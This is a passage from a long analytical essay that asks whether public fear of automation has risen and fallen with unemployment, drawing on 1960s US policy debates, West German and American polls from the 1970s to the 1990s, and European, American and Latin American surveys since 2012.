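A recession began less than two years later, and another followed in 1960. In 1961 Time magazine, as quoted by the World Economic Forum, wrote that rising unemployment had "raised some new alarms around an old scare word: automation".

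The recessions were short, but unemployment didn't fall back to its earlier level afterward. It was 2.9% in 1953, 4.3% in 1957 and 5.5% in 1959, all years when the economy was at or near a peak. *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) names this persistent unemployment as a source of the belief that machines were destroying jobs. It is the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, a panel of business leaders, union officials and academics that Congress created to investigate that belief.

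National averages also hid much of the insecurity. Even in early 1966, after two years of improvement, there were 700,000 fewer factory production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War. Coal mining lost 46% of its jobs between 1947 and 1954. In 1964 an average of 3.9 million people were unemployed, but 14.1 million, about one in six of those who worked or looked for work, were unemployed at some point in the year.

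The Commission's figures partly support Benanav's argument about a chronic shortage of jobs, which had seemed a poor fit for these decades. Output grew by only 2.4% a year between 1953 and 1960, less than half the 5.2% of the previous six years. His argument fits the early 1960s less well, when growth picked up to about 4.5% a year but the alarm continued, perhaps because unemployment was still above 5%.

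### Kennedy called automation the main domestic challenge

In June 1960, about two months after the second recession began, presidential candidate John F. Kennedy addressed union members in Michigan. In his *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy at the AFL-CIO Convention* (1960), he described automation as both a promise of abundance and a "dark menace". He said that it was creating fear among workers and their families, and that he had seen West Virginia miners who had lost their jobs to machines and could not feed their children.

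Kennedy had reason to dwell on unions' worries when he spoke to them as a candidate, but he continued to talk about automation as president, after the recession had ended. At a press conference in February 1962, a reporter told him that the Labor Department estimated machines were replacing about 1.8 million workers a year. He replied that keeping full employment while automation replaced workers was "the major domestic challenge, really, of the sixties", according to *The President's News Conference* (1962).

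Kennedy added that the country needed 25,000 new jobs every week for ten years, for displaced workers and people entering the labour market. That is 1.3 million jobs a year, fewer than the 1.8 million supposedly needed for displaced workers alone. The two figures may have measured different things, since many displaced workers take over jobs from people who retire or move on, but even so they show how loosely people used such numbers.

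He said in both 1960 and 1962 that a growing economy could absorb many of the displaced workers, and he did not predict permanent mass unemployment. In 1960 he called growth policies the "real key". The 1955 subcommittee had reached a similar conclusion. But by 1962 unemployment was still higher than in 1955, even after a year of economic expansion, so the same belief about machines came with much more worry.

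### The Triple Revolution said the jobs were not coming back

The most radical warning came in March 1964, after three years of recovery. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of writers, academics and activists, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. Its signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the civil rights organiser Bayard Rustin.

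The signers argued that cybernated industry could produce almost without limit while needing ever less human labour. Most people received their income through a job, so fewer jobs would mean fewer customers, even as machines made it possible to supply everyone. The signers wanted to keep the machines and have the government guarantee every person and family an adequate income "as a matter of right", whether or not they worked.

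Unemployment was slightly lower than a year earlier, but the memorandum called its apparent stability at around 5.5% misleading because so many people had given up looking for work. The signers estimated that more than 8 million people without jobs wanted one, twice the official number. They put unemployment at about 15% among teenagers and 30% among Black teenagers.

These were reasonable objections to the unemployment rate, but they don't establish that machines were the cause, because people also stop looking for work when employers have too few customers to hire anyone. The memorandum predicted that Black unemployment would not fall substantially, but official unemployment among nonwhite workers, most of whom were Black, fell from nearly 10% in 1964 to about 7% in 1966, though it was still about twice the white rate. The memorandum also predicted that private industry would soon create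 no significant number of jobs, but total employment grew by about 1.8 million between 1964 and 1965 alone.

The government was already concerned about automation when the memorandum arrived. Johnson had asked Congress for a commission on it two weeks earlier. In his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1964), he wrote of lost jobs and "the spectre of poverty in the midst of plenty". By the time Congress agreed in August, the economy was already booming, according to The New York Review of Books, though unemployment was still about 5%, above the 4% that Johnson's economic advisers considered normal.

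The timing fits poorly with the claim that fear rises and falls with the economy, because output had been growing since early 1961. It fits better if fear follows people's chances of finding work, which had recovered much more slowly.

### Too few jobs, or the wrong workers?

A dispute among economists lay behind the public argument, and Küsters and Schneider pair it with the debate of the 1930s. Both sides agreed that unemployment was too high but disagreed about why it had stayed high after the recessions.

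One side thought much of the unemployment was structural, meaning that the unemployed did not fit the available jobs. A former coal miner in West Virginia, for example, could not easily become an electronics technician in Boston. If the government cut taxes and people spent more, electronics firms would compete for the few trained technicians, pushing up wages and prices, while the miner stayed unemployed. Structuralists therefore expected an economic expansion to cause labour shortages while unemployment was still high, and to help people with little education least.

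*Automation and the State*, a Commentary article by one of the memorandum's signers, made this case against Johnson's economic advisers. It argued that the economy had recently grown by as much as 6% a year without creating jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled. Industries such as cars, steel and clothing were mature, so they were unlikely to sell enough additional goods to replace the jobs automation had eliminated.

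The other side blamed weak demand. If customers bought more, firms would need more workers and would train the least educated, whom they had previously turned away. Unemployment would then fall widely, and most of all in that group.

The National Commission explained this by picturing workers in a queue, with those most attractive to employers at the front. Employers hire from the front, and the number of jobs determines how far back they go. Suppose 100 people are competing for 94 jobs. If the person at the back takes a course and moves up ten places, someone else is left without work, and six people are still unemployed. On this view, training affects who is unemployed, but only more jobs can reduce the total. The Commission noted that discrimination also put people at the back of the queue, whatever their skills.

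### The tax cut seemed to settle the argument

Congress cut taxes in early 1964, when unemployment was 5.4%. By the time the Commission finished its report two years later, the rate had fallen to 4.0%. Unemployment fell most among the least educated, as the demand side of the debate had predicted. In 1965, it fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among people with no more than eight years of schooling, from 4.8% to 4.1% among high school graduates without further education, and from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates.

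Factories were also hiring again. In the mid-1960s the Detroit Free Press reported that manufacturing had added more than a million production workers in three years, and that automation, "the growling monster of five years ago", had proved surprisingly tame. That would put the height of the alarm around 1960, when the second recession began. One newspaper's recollection is only modest evidence, though Detroit had more reason than most cities to remember the alarm.

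The Commission concluded that rapid technological progress had not caused the persistent unemployment. It found that machines helped determine which workers lost their jobs, but that the total number out of work depended mainly on demand. The Commission's members included Reuther and Thomas Watson of the computer maker IBM, who had very different interests in the answer. Reuther and several other members complained that the report lacked urgency, though they accepted most of its analysis.

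To keep unemployment steady, output has to grow at roughly the growth rate of output per hour plus that of the labour force, minus the rate at which average working hours fall. For the late 1960s, the Commission expected output per hour to rise by 2.8% a year and the labour force by 1.9%, while hours fell by perhaps 0.3%. Output would have to grow by about 4.4% a year to stop unemployment from rising. The Commission calculated that only 0.4 percentage points of extra growth a year between 1953 and 1960 would have prevented the rise in unemployment over that period.

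But the same arithmetic can be used to blame machines. As the Commission acknowledged, unemployment would also have risen more slowly if productivity had grown more slowly. It blamed demand partly because it thought the government should change demand, since holding back productivity would make the country poorer. A worker replaced by a machine in 1958 could accept this arithmetic and still correctly say that he had lost his job to the machine.

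Technological change had also sped up somewhat. Output per hour in the private economy rose by about 3.2% a year after 1947, compared with 2% in the previous 35 years, although the increase was smaller outside farming. One study for the Commission found that, for 20 major innovations, the time from discovery to commercial use had fallen from about 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 after the Second World War. People who felt that machines were arriving faster were probably right, though the Commission found no sharp break with the past.

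### Did the Vietnam War spoil the test?

Some economists doubted that the tax cut had settled the dispute, because war spending rose soon afterwards. Military orders created jobs, and the draft took young men, whose unemployment rate was especially high, out of the civilian labour market. The Commission credited both expansionary policy and the war with reducing unemployment, and warned against becoming complacent because of a temporary rise in defence spending.

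The timing helps to separate the effects of the tax cut from those of the Vietnam War. Official monthly figures show that unemployment had fallen by about a percentage point since the tax cut, to 4.4%, by July 1965, when Johnson announced a large increase in troops. Until then, the war was too small to explain much of that fall. Some of it may have come from a recovery that began before the tax cut.

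War orders are also a kind of demand. If factories hired unskilled workers to fill them, those workers were employable, which is evidence against the strict structural view. The military draft is a better objection, because it can lower unemployment without any employer hiring the workers who are usually hired last.

The Vietnam War was weaker evidence against "The Triple Revolution." Before the escalation, that memorandum had argued that military and space spending, then about 10% of national output, was hiding the effects of automation, and that unemployment would be several times higher without it. More war spending could not disprove this claim, but it could not confirm it either, since a sudden cut in any spending that large would put many people out of work, with or without computers.

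The least educated may also have gained less than the figures suggest, if some of them had stopped looking for work. Even after the improvement, their unemployment rate was about four times that of college graduates. The experience of 1964–66 is strong evidence that demand could reduce unemployment much further than structuralists had expected, but it doesn't show that training and location had no effect.

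### What workers had experienced

Politicians, experts and journalists produced most of this record, so it is a poor guide to how many ordinary workers were afraid. The Commission's chairman, the economist Howard Bowen, wrote in its introduction that the vast majority of people accepted technological change as beneficial, but he cited no survey.

A more direct source is the economist Eva Mueller's national survey of the American labour force. *Technological Advance in an Expanding Economy, 1967*, whose results appeared in 1969, used personal interviews to ask workers how new machines had affected their pay, promotions, job steadiness and unemployment. It also covered job satisfaction and the connection between new machines and training. This had an advantage over asking people whether they feared automation in general, because workers could describe changes they had lived through.

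But a typist whose new electric machine made her work easier could still fear that a computer would replace her in ten years. Mueller also interviewed people when unemployment was 3.8%, so a worker displaced the previous year had a much better chance of finding another job than one displaced in 1958 or 1961. The survey left out people who had given up looking for work, who were the main concern of the Triple Revolution memorandum. A single survey taken during a boom cannot show whether workers had been more worried during the recessions.

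### West Germans debated automation with hardly anyone unemployed

West Germany is a useful comparison because it had much less unemployment. The official rate fell from over 5% in the mid-1950s to about 1% in 1960, and stayed around or below that level until a brief recession in 1966–67. If people discussed the dangers of machines only when jobs were scarce, West Germans should have lost interest.

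Economic downturns did not drive fear of automation in the 1950s and 1960s. Schwarz (2015), in *Zauberschlüssel zu einem Zukunftsparadies der Menschheit* ("Magic Key to a Future Paradise for Humanity"), compares debates about automation in the two German states during this period, which he describes as a golden age for both. In the West, the Social Democrats discussed automation as a second industrial revolution, the metalworkers' union IG Metall held international conferences on it, and engineers tried to make the debate more factual.

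The West German debate was also about more than jobs. Social Democrats and engineers considered the cultural and political effects of automation, while the unions discussed training and the growing role of government. People can care about these subjects even at full employment. The title of Schwarz's study suggests that many Germans also had great hopes for automation. So the comparison shows that there can be a lively debate about automation without a slump, but not how frightened West Germans were. Surveys asked them about computers and jobs in the 1980s, when unemployment was much higher.

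East Germany is a less useful test. The ruling party held that automation had harmful social effects only under capitalism, and the official trade unions adopted the same position. Workers who disagreed could rarely say so in public, so the official optimism is very weak evidence of how they felt about automation.

Jobs were plentiful at the time of the American hearings of 1955 and the West German conferences, and automation attracted wide attention in both countries because it was new and impressive. In the United States, discussion of automation became more pessimistic after unemployment rose and stayed up. This favours the view that a downturn amplifies concern about a technology people have already noticed, although the comparison is rough because the two countries had different unions and welfare systems.

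### Retraining, public jobs and a guaranteed income

Hardly anyone in the American debate wanted to ban the machines. Most proposals aimed to help displaced workers. The Triple Revolution memorandum suggested using government licences to regulate the speed of cybernation, but it supported more cybernation in the long run.

In 1960 Kennedy called for more retraining and for workers to keep their unemployment benefits while they trained. In May 1961 he told Congress that the recession was over but that large-scale unemployment in prosperity "would be intolerable", according to a transcript on Spreaker. He asked for a four-year programme to train several hundred thousand people, especially in places with chronic unemployment. Kennedy's *Statement by the President on Receiving Report on Automation* lists further ideas from a committee of advisers, including tax cuts, public works and possibly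 shorter working hours.

Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act in March 1962, largely to help experienced workers whose skills had become outdated. As unemployment fell, officials directed more of the training to young people and the poor. The National Commission reported that the programme's economic returns covered its cost, though in such a strong labour market some trainees would probably have found work anyway. Congress replaced the law in 1973, but the federal government has paid for job training ever since.

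The Commission's own proposals went much further. It wanted the government to guarantee families a minimum income and to act as an employer of last resort, giving useful public jobs to people private employers would not hire. It also recommended 14 years of free public education, help for families who had to move for work, and a national computer system to match people with jobs. By the time it published these ideas in February 1966, unemployment was 3.8% (Conversable Economist, 2014), and the economic worry that had led to its creation was fading.

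Weaker versions of some of the proposals remained after that worry faded. In 1969 President Richard Nixon proposed a minimum income for families with children, which passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate. Congress created an income floor for elderly, blind and disabled people in 1972, and it paid for public service jobs from the 1970s until the early 1980s. The Commission had also suggested studying a fund to protect workers' pensions, and in 1974 Congress set up a federal pension insurer, which still exists.

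## Did fear of computers and robots follow unemployment in the 1970s and 1980s?

From the 1970s onward, pollsters repeated some questions about technology over the years, so fear can be compared directly with unemployment. The results only weakly support the idea that downturns drive fear. In West Germany, which has the best data, three-quarters of people already agreed in 1980 that computers destroyed jobs. Unemployment more than doubled in the next three years, but that share hardly changed.

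### Californians mostly liked automation in 1972

*They Watch and Wonder* (La Porte and Metlay, 1973) reported on interviews with 980 Californians in the summer of 1972. Of these, 64% thought automated factories had made life better and 19% thought worse. National unemployment was 5.6%, about the same as in 1962, when President Kennedy called automation the main domestic challenge of the decade.

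When interviewers asked these respondents to rank seven considerations in deciding whether to develop a technology, however, its effect on employment came first, narrowly ahead of pollution.

Poorer people were less enthusiastic about existing technology. La Porte and Metlay combined opinions on household appliances, cars, automated factories, atomic weapons and the space programme. About 30% of people with incomes under $3,000 thought these had made life worse overall, compared with 13% of those with $20,000 or more. Politics made a bigger difference, with 40% of strong liberals and 14% of strong conservatives holding this view. But income had no clear connection with support for a dozen new or improved technologies, such as solar power and urban railways.

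### The British microchip alarm came before the recession

Cheap microprocessors, which put the central part of a computer on a single chip, revived the argument about jobs in the late 1970s. In March 1978 the BBC broadcast *Now the Chips Are Down*, a documentary warning that the chip would eliminate many kinds of work. In 1979 the union leader Clive Jenkins and his colleague Barrie Sherman published *The Collapse of Work*.

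Britain's deep recession began only in 1980, so it can't have started the alarm. But the late 1970s were hardly prosperous. Unemployment rose from below 4% in 1974 to about 5.5% in 1978 and 1979, then passed 11% in 1983.

This order of events fits the view that a new technology starts the fear. It is less clear whether the recession then increased that fear, since a documentary and a book don't show how many people were worried. Once factories began to close, Britons could also blame high interest rates and the new government's economic policy.

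### West German polls on computers and jobs

West German unions also warned about microprocessors before unemployment was at its worst. *Die Debatte um die Technikfeindlichkeit in der BRD in den 1980er Jahren* (Rothenhäusler, 2013) describes a 1979 poster on which the country's main union federation called microprocessors "job killers" and added that the unions were not machine breakers. Unemployment was then about 4%, up from about 1% in the early 1970s but less than half its 1983 level.

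Several polling institutes asked West Germans whether technology destroyed jobs. Jaufmann and Kistler (1986) put the institutes' results on one chart in *Arbeitsplatzvernichtung durch neue Technologien?* ("Are New Technologies Destroying Jobs?"). They argued that one institute's results could not establish a trend, because each institute has its own wording and methods, and that a real change in opinion should appear in every institute's results.

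They concluded that fear had risen since 1980. When pollsters simply asked people whether they agreed with a statement such as "the use of computers destroys many jobs", about 70% did. Only 40% to 50% agreed when they could also answer "partly", or when the question was less direct. Fear also tended to be higher when the question mentioned computers or automation than when it mentioned only technology or technical progress. Results from different institutes often differed by ten percentage points or more, so a politician could easily find a figure to support either side.

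Some of the questions referred to unemployment directly. The EMNID institute told people that unemployment in the country had been fairly high for some time, and asked them to pick the three main reasons from a list that included automation. The Allensbach institute asked whether modern technology was to blame for high unemployment or was needed to compete with other countries. These questions make sense only when unemployment is high, and they measure what people blame for it rather than whether they are afraid of machines.

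Jaufmann and Kistler also drew the official unemployment rate on their chart, and saw "a certain similarity" between its course and the poll results.

### Why two rising lines prove little

Unemployment rose steeply from 1980 to 1983 and then stayed at about 9%. Many other things followed a somewhat similar pattern in the early 1980s, including the number of computers in offices and support for the Green party. A few yearly figures that all rise together provide little more evidence than a single observation. A better test is whether fear also falls when unemployment falls.

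Fear rose among supporters of every party except the Greens, which suggests a cause that affected most of the country. Either unemployment or the spread of computers could have been that cause. The Greens' supporters had been unusually fearful in 1980, and Jaufmann and Kistler suggested that the party had since attracted a wider range of voters.

Later polls allow a better test. *Ambivalenz und Widersprüche* ("Ambivalence and Contradictions") (Hennen 1997), a report for the German parliament, gives EMNID's results up to 1994. The table compares them with official West German unemployment rates, rounded to the nearest half point. The third column shows the share of people who agreed that computers, robots and computer workstations destroy jobs and increase unemployment. The last column shows the share who thought technical progress, for example in computers, brought humanity more advantages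 than disadvantages.

| Year | Unemployment | Computers destroy jobs | Progress is an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 4% | 75% | 76% |
| 1981 | 5.5% | 73% | 66% |
| 1983 | 9% | 77% | 63% |
| 1985 | 9.5% | 70% | 69% |
| 1987 | 9% | 74% | 70% |
| 1989 | 8% | 56% | 78% |
| 1990 | 7% | 52% | 81% |
| 1992 | 6.5% | 64% | 75% |
| 1994 | 9% | 71% | 63% |

Between 1980 and 1983, unemployment rose by five points and job fear by only two, a change small enough to be sampling error. From 1987 to 1990, unemployment fell by two points and job fear by 22. By 1992 unemployment was lower still, but job fear had begun to rise again. (The report's text gives 65% for 1989 instead of 56%, which would make the fall more sudden but no smaller.)

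A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of figures move together, on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no consistent relation. Across all nine polls, the correlation between unemployment and job fear is almost exactly zero. Without the 1980 and 1981 polls, it is about 0.7, which is fairly strong but based on only seven polls. The answer therefore depends heavily on those two early polls, taken when unemployment was still fairly low but the microchip was already in the news.

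The recession of the early 1980s may have had an effect that this question couldn't detect. Three-quarters of people already agreed in 1980, and the share who agree doesn't rise when people who already agree become more worried. The wording may also have exaggerated the later fall, because the statement includes the claim that computers increase unemployment, which is harder to believe when unemployment is falling.

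Another institute, Basis Research, found the opposite trend. The share of West Germans who expected technical progress to cost jobs rose from 59% in 1987 to 74% in 1990 (Hennen 1994, *Ist die (deutsche) Öffentlichkeit "technikfeindlich"?*, "Is the (German) Public 'Hostile to Technology'?"). Jaufmann and Kistler hold that a real change should appear at every institute, and by that standard it is uncertain whether job fear fell at all in those years. However, the two institutes asked different questions, and Basis Research had earlier used lists of varying lengths for its question, which can affect the answers.

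### Were West Germans hostile to technology?

West German politicians were meanwhile arguing about whether the public had turned against technology altogether. In July 1979, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt warned parliament that fear could lead to a general hostility to technology and threaten the country's stability. Employers' associations and conservative politicians later accused the Greens, the unions and young people of such hostility.

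The Allensbach institute asked West Germans whether technology was more of a blessing or a curse. In 1966, 72% called it a blessing, but by 1981 only about 30% did. In a study for the state of Baden-Württemberg, the institute concluded that about one young person in five was hostile to technology.

Yet the share who called technology a curse peaked at only 13%, in 1981. Most of those who stopped calling it a blessing answered "partly" instead, and the group giving that answer roughly tripled between 1966 and 1987. Hennen therefore told parliament in 1994 that enthusiasm had given way to mixed feelings, and that no survey had found a hostile majority. In 1991, only 5% to 7% of West Germans were negative about both technology in general and a particular area of it, such as technology at work.

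West German unemployment rose from under 1% to more than 5% between 1966 and 1981, so the economy may have contributed to the loss of enthusiasm. But West Germans also became much more concerned about pollution over the same period, and tens of thousands protested against nuclear power stations. The politicians who complained of hostility to technology often had such disputes in mind. Helmut Engler, the science minister of Baden-Württemberg, said it could be seen in campaigns against acid rain, polluted water and hormones in veal, none of which had much to do with jobs.

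The claim that young people were hostile to technology was also weak. A study by the Infratest institute from about the same time as Allensbach's raised doubts about it, and later surveys generally found that young people viewed technology more favourably than older people did.

The argument died down in the early 1990s. Rothenhäusler finds the reasons unclear, since support for nuclear power was still falling. The job market doesn't explain it either, because unemployment had just risen sharply in the former East Germany and was about to rise in the west.

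### People could like computers and still expect job losses

West Germans' general view of technology improved slightly between the early 1980s and about 1990, although unemployment stayed high for most of that time. Their view of technology at work improved more, from 61% positive in 1985 to 79% in 1990, according to Basis Research. The share who expected technical progress to eliminate jobs barely changed over the same period, from 76% to 74%.

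Allensbach found that opposition to using more computers at work fell from 41% in 1986 to 21% in 1992. People may have become more accepting of computers because they were getting used to them. By 1991, about a fifth of West German households owned one.

Many people valued technology while expecting it to destroy jobs. In a 1992 survey, 95% agreed that technology keeps the economy competitive and about 76% agreed that it leads to job losses, so at least seven in ten must have agreed with both. For these people, expecting job losses did not mean opposing technology.

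Job fear and general attitudes diverged in Basis Research's polls but not in EMNID's. EMNID found that approval of technical progress was highest in 1990, when job fear was lowest. Approval then fell and job fear rose. Approval also tracked unemployment more closely than job fear did. It fell from 76% to 63% between 1980 and 1983, as unemployment climbed, and fell to 63% again in 1994.

This is surprising if downturns mainly make people afraid for their jobs. Worry about jobs may have spread to technology as a whole, which is called affect generalization. Or EMNID's question may have made people think about work because it mentioned computers. But even in these polls, approval recovered to 70% by 1987, while unemployment was still about 9%.

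### American approval of science was high after the recession of 1981–82

Congress began to study robots before the American recession was apparent. Its Office of Technology Assessment held a workshop on the social effects of robots in July 1981, the month the recession began. The Joint Economic Committee published a staff study on robotics and the economy in March 1982. By the end of that year, unemployment was almost 11%.

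The country then had only a few thousand industrial robots and about 12 million people out of work, so robots can have caused very little of the unemployment. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that computer-controlled manufacturing was unlikely to cause significant national unemployment in the near term. It was more concerned about regions that depended on metalworking, where displaced workers would find few other jobs. The subcommittee that studied automation in 1955 had worried about towns like Altoona for a similar reason.

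The public does not seem to have turned against technology in general. Pollsters repeatedly asked Americans whether science and technology did more good than harm, and the National Science Board's *Science Indicators* (1985) collects the results. The share answering "more good" was 52% in 1976 and 73% in early 1983, when unemployment was still above 10%. It then fell to 63% in 1984 and 58% in 1985, as the economy recovered.

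The rise between 1976 and 1983 is doubtful because a different company ran the later polls, and fewer of its respondents answered "don't know". The fall after 1983 is more reliable because one company ran all three polls. That fall is the opposite of what we would expect if hard times turned people against technology. Most of the people who stopped giving the positive answer seem to have moved to the view that science and technology do about as much good as harm. The share who saw more harm than good rose only from 3% to 5%.

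This question is about science as well as technology and doesn't mention jobs. An American car worker in 1983 could have been grateful for new medicines and still feared the robots on the assembly line.

### Job fear was common in countries with little unemployment

Surveys from 1989 and 1990 allow comparisons between countries. Interviewers asked people whether they agreed that computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated. Some of the results, which Hennen reports, appear here with approximate unemployment rates from official statistics.

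| Country | Unemployment | Expect more jobs created than lost |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 17% | 19% |
| Ireland | 15% | 20% |
| France | 9% | 19% |
| Luxembourg | under 2% | 23% |
| West Germany | 8% | 24% |
| Britain | 7% | 27% |
| United States | 5.5% | 39% |
| Canada | 7.5% | 52% |

The two countries with the most unemployment, Spain and Ireland, were among the least optimistic. But the French were just as pessimistic with much less unemployment, and people in Luxembourg, where almost no one was unemployed, were only slightly more hopeful. Canadians were far more optimistic than Americans even though Canada had higher unemployment, although the Canadian question was worded slightly differently. Unemployment evidently explains only a small part of the differences in opinion between countries.

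In a 1990 survey, 56% of Japanese respondents feared that technology kills jobs, even though unemployment there was only about 2%. That is slightly more than the 52% EMNID found in West Germany that year, though the questions may not be directly comparable.

### Record unemployment in 1997 moved three questions in different directions

In early 1997 the number of unemployed people in reunified Germany reached 4.7 million, the highest since the Second World War. The survey in Hennen's 1997 report took place that February and March. Its 3,069 respondents were asked three general questions about technology that pollsters had used before.

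In the west, the share who described their personal attitude to technology as positive fell from 76% in 1994 to 48%. The share who thought technical progress was an advantage to humanity was almost unchanged, at 65%. Among all respondents, 62% agreed that modern technology had more positive than negative effects, up from 47% in 1992.

Changes in method explain some of this. In 1993 and 1994, the question about personal attitudes used different answer labels, which drew more positive replies. In 1997, that question also came after others about whether technology could help with problems such as unemployment, while the statement about positive effects came near the start of the interview.

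The three questions may also have made people think of different things. Answers about personal attitudes depended most on whether people thought Germany needed more technology to compete with other countries. Among those who agreed most strongly that it did, 73% had a positive attitude, compared with 21% of those who disagreed. Answers about positive and negative effects depended more on trust in technical experts. Hennen hypothesizes that people asked about their personal attitude were thinking of the country's economic troubles. If so, a downturn may affect answers mainly when a question makes people think of the economy.

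In the same survey, about 89% of people said that rationalisation (reorganising work so that it needs fewer people, often with new machines) was an important cause of unemployment. Almost as many named foreign competition, and 75% named immigration. People could evidently blame both machines and foreigners, so a rise in one kind of blame need not reduce the other.

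## Have surveys since 2008 found more fear when and where the economy was worse?

Surveys since 2008 have mostly not found more fear when and where the economy was worse. Between 2012 and 2017, Europeans became warier of robots while unemployment fell. In 2021, just after the pandemic recession, Americans were less likely to expect automation to reduce jobs than they had been in 2018. Differences between countries show no consistent pattern. The clearest link is that people who have been unemployed are more afraid that machines will take their own jobs.

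Except where noted, these surveys predate the spread of chatbots such as ChatGPT, which began in late 2022. None of the repeated questions was asked before 2012, so they don't cover the Great Recession of 2007–2009.

### Europeans became warier of robots as unemployment fell

The largest set of repeated questions comes from Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel combined its surveys from 2012, 2014 and 2017, which covered 80,396 people in 27 countries. Interviewers met people in person and described a robot as a machine that can help with everyday tasks, for example on a factory floor or in a rescue. They asked three general questions about robots, which Gnambs and Appel combined into a score from 0 to 9. The interviewers also asked how comfortable people would feel about robots doing particular things, from 0 (totally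 uncomfortable) to 9 (totally comfortable).

The table gives the average answers, along with approximate EU unemployment rates from official statistics.

| | March 2012 | December 2014 | March 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU unemployment | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| General view of robots | 6.2 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| A robot assisting you at work | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| A robot operating on you | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| A robot helping elderly or infirm people | not asked | 3.4 | 3.3 |
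| Travelling in a driverless car | not asked | 2.7 | 2.9 |

Over the five years, comfort with a robot at work fell by 0.30 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary, and the general score fell by 0.21. These changes are modest, but Gnambs and Appel point out that researchers who deliberately try to change people's attitudes usually achieve about as much.

Nearly all the drop in comfort with robots at work came after 2014, when unemployment was falling. If scarce jobs were the main reason people feared robots, comfort should have risen. European unemployment in early 2017 was still slightly above its 2008 level of about 7%, which might explain why some fear remained but not why it grew.

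Although people became less comfortable with robots at work, they were slightly more willing in 2017 than before to have a robot operate on them or to ride in a driverless car. Gnambs and Appel suggest that news reports about robots replacing workers may have caused the drop in comfort at work, though they had no data to test this. They also suggest that a technology becomes more frightening as it gets closer to everyday life. That fits the results less well, because driverless cars were getting closer too.

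Changes within countries provide another rough test. In Portugal, unemployment fell from about 16% in 2012 to 9% in 2017, and people's general view of robots stayed the same. In Sweden, unemployment fell only from about 8% to 7%, and the general view worsened by 0.41 standard deviations. Portugal's recovery may have protected it from a rise in wariness that affected the rest of Europe. But Italians' views hardly changed either, and Italy had slightly more unemployment in 2017 than in 2012. Swedes had also started with unusually favourable views, so their views had more room to fall.

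### American worry fell in good times and in bad

Ipsos' *Americans Getting Less Concerned, More Upbeat About Automation* (2018) compares two online polls of about 3,000 adults each, taken in the summers of 2017 and 2018. The share of workers who worried about losing their job to automation fell by nine points to 26%, and the share who expected machines to be doing their job in 20 years fell by eight points to 32%. The labour market was already strong, and unemployment fell from 4.3% to 3.8% between the polls.

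This fits the idea that a good economy reduces fear, but a half-point change in unemployment seems too small to explain a nine-point drop. Worries that have little to do with work also receded. Concern that automation isolates people fell by 12 points, and concern about its safety fell by seven, the same as concern about job destruction. People aged 65 and over changed their views the most, although most of them did not have jobs.

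A good economy could have made people less anxious about everything, which would be affect generalization in reverse. The two samples may also have differed. Ipsos recruited people through online panels and websites, not at random from the whole population, so one year's respondents may have been keener on technology.

Morning Consult's *Americans -- Especially Democrats, High Earners and the Highly Educated -- Are Warming Up* compares a second pair of polls, from May 2018 and May 2021. Unemployment was 3.8% at the first poll and 5.8% at the second. Yet the share of adults who thought automation would reduce job opportunities in the country fell from 59% to 48%, and the share who thought it had hurt American workers fell from 48% to 40%.

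Fear for one's own job did not fall in the same way. In both years, about one person in five thought they were likely to lose their job to automation. By 2021, fewer people thought this was unlikely, and more had no opinion.

The unemployment rate probably overstates how bad May 2021 was for job seekers. Employers were advertising a near-record number of vacancies, so someone who lost a job had a reasonable chance of finding another. The results therefore fit the view that fear follows people's expectations of finding a job better than the view that it follows unemployment.

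The groups the pandemic hit hardest did not become more afraid for jobs in general. Among people earning less than $50,000 a year, the share who expected automation to reduce jobs fell by nine points, although at least half still expected it. Among those earning more than $100,000, the share fell by 18 points to 39%.

It also fell by 18 points among Democrats. Their party had won the presidency between the two polls, and Americans tend to judge the economy more favourably when their own party is in power. Some Democrats may have become more optimistic about jobs in general without changing their minds about robots.

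### Was there more fear during the 2020 recession?

Morning Consult's second poll came a year after the worst of the pandemic recession. The clearest sign that fear rose during the crisis comes from a survey by Boston Consulting Group and TotalJobs, a recruitment website. According to Tech Monitor, 35% of British workers in the survey said their fear of automation had increased. In Southeast Asian countries, more than half of respondents thought technology was a bigger risk to their job than it had been a year earlier.

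This is weak evidence, because the survey relied on people's memory of how they had felt before the pandemic. Someone interviewed in a frightening year might agree that almost any risk had grown. People may also have been reacting to real changes in technology. Frey told Tech Monitor that the shift to online shopping and self-service checkouts was a legitimate reason to worry about cashiers' jobs.

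Latin America had an especially deep recession in 2020, when output fell by about 7%. *Will AI Take My Job?* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) uses four rounds of the regional survey Latinobarómetro, covering 48,403 people in 16 countries. In 2018, about 84% of respondents agreed that robots could take their job or a family member's job. In 2020, fewer than half agreed that robots would take their own job within ten years.

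Fear may have fallen much less than that, or not at all. The 2018 question covered the whole family and set no time limit, so more people could agree with it. No respondents strongly disagreed in 2018, compared with more than 12% in each later round, so the survey method may also have differed.

The questions from 2020 and 2023 are almost the same, which makes the answers easier to compare. Fear was slightly higher in 2023, when the region had largely recovered from the recession. But ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and the publicity around it may have increased fear enough to hide any effect of the recovery. There was no matching question just before the pandemic, so the survey can't show whether the recession made people more afraid.

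### Newspaper coverage of AI began to climb when unemployment was high

Newspapers provide a longer record than these polls, though mainly of how much attention a subject gets. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million New York Times articles published between 1986 and 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three people to read each paragraph and record any hopes or worries it contained.

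The share of articles that discussed AI rose sharply from late 2009. American unemployment reached 10% that October, its highest level since 1983, so the timing seems to fit the idea that a bad economy makes people pay more attention to machines.

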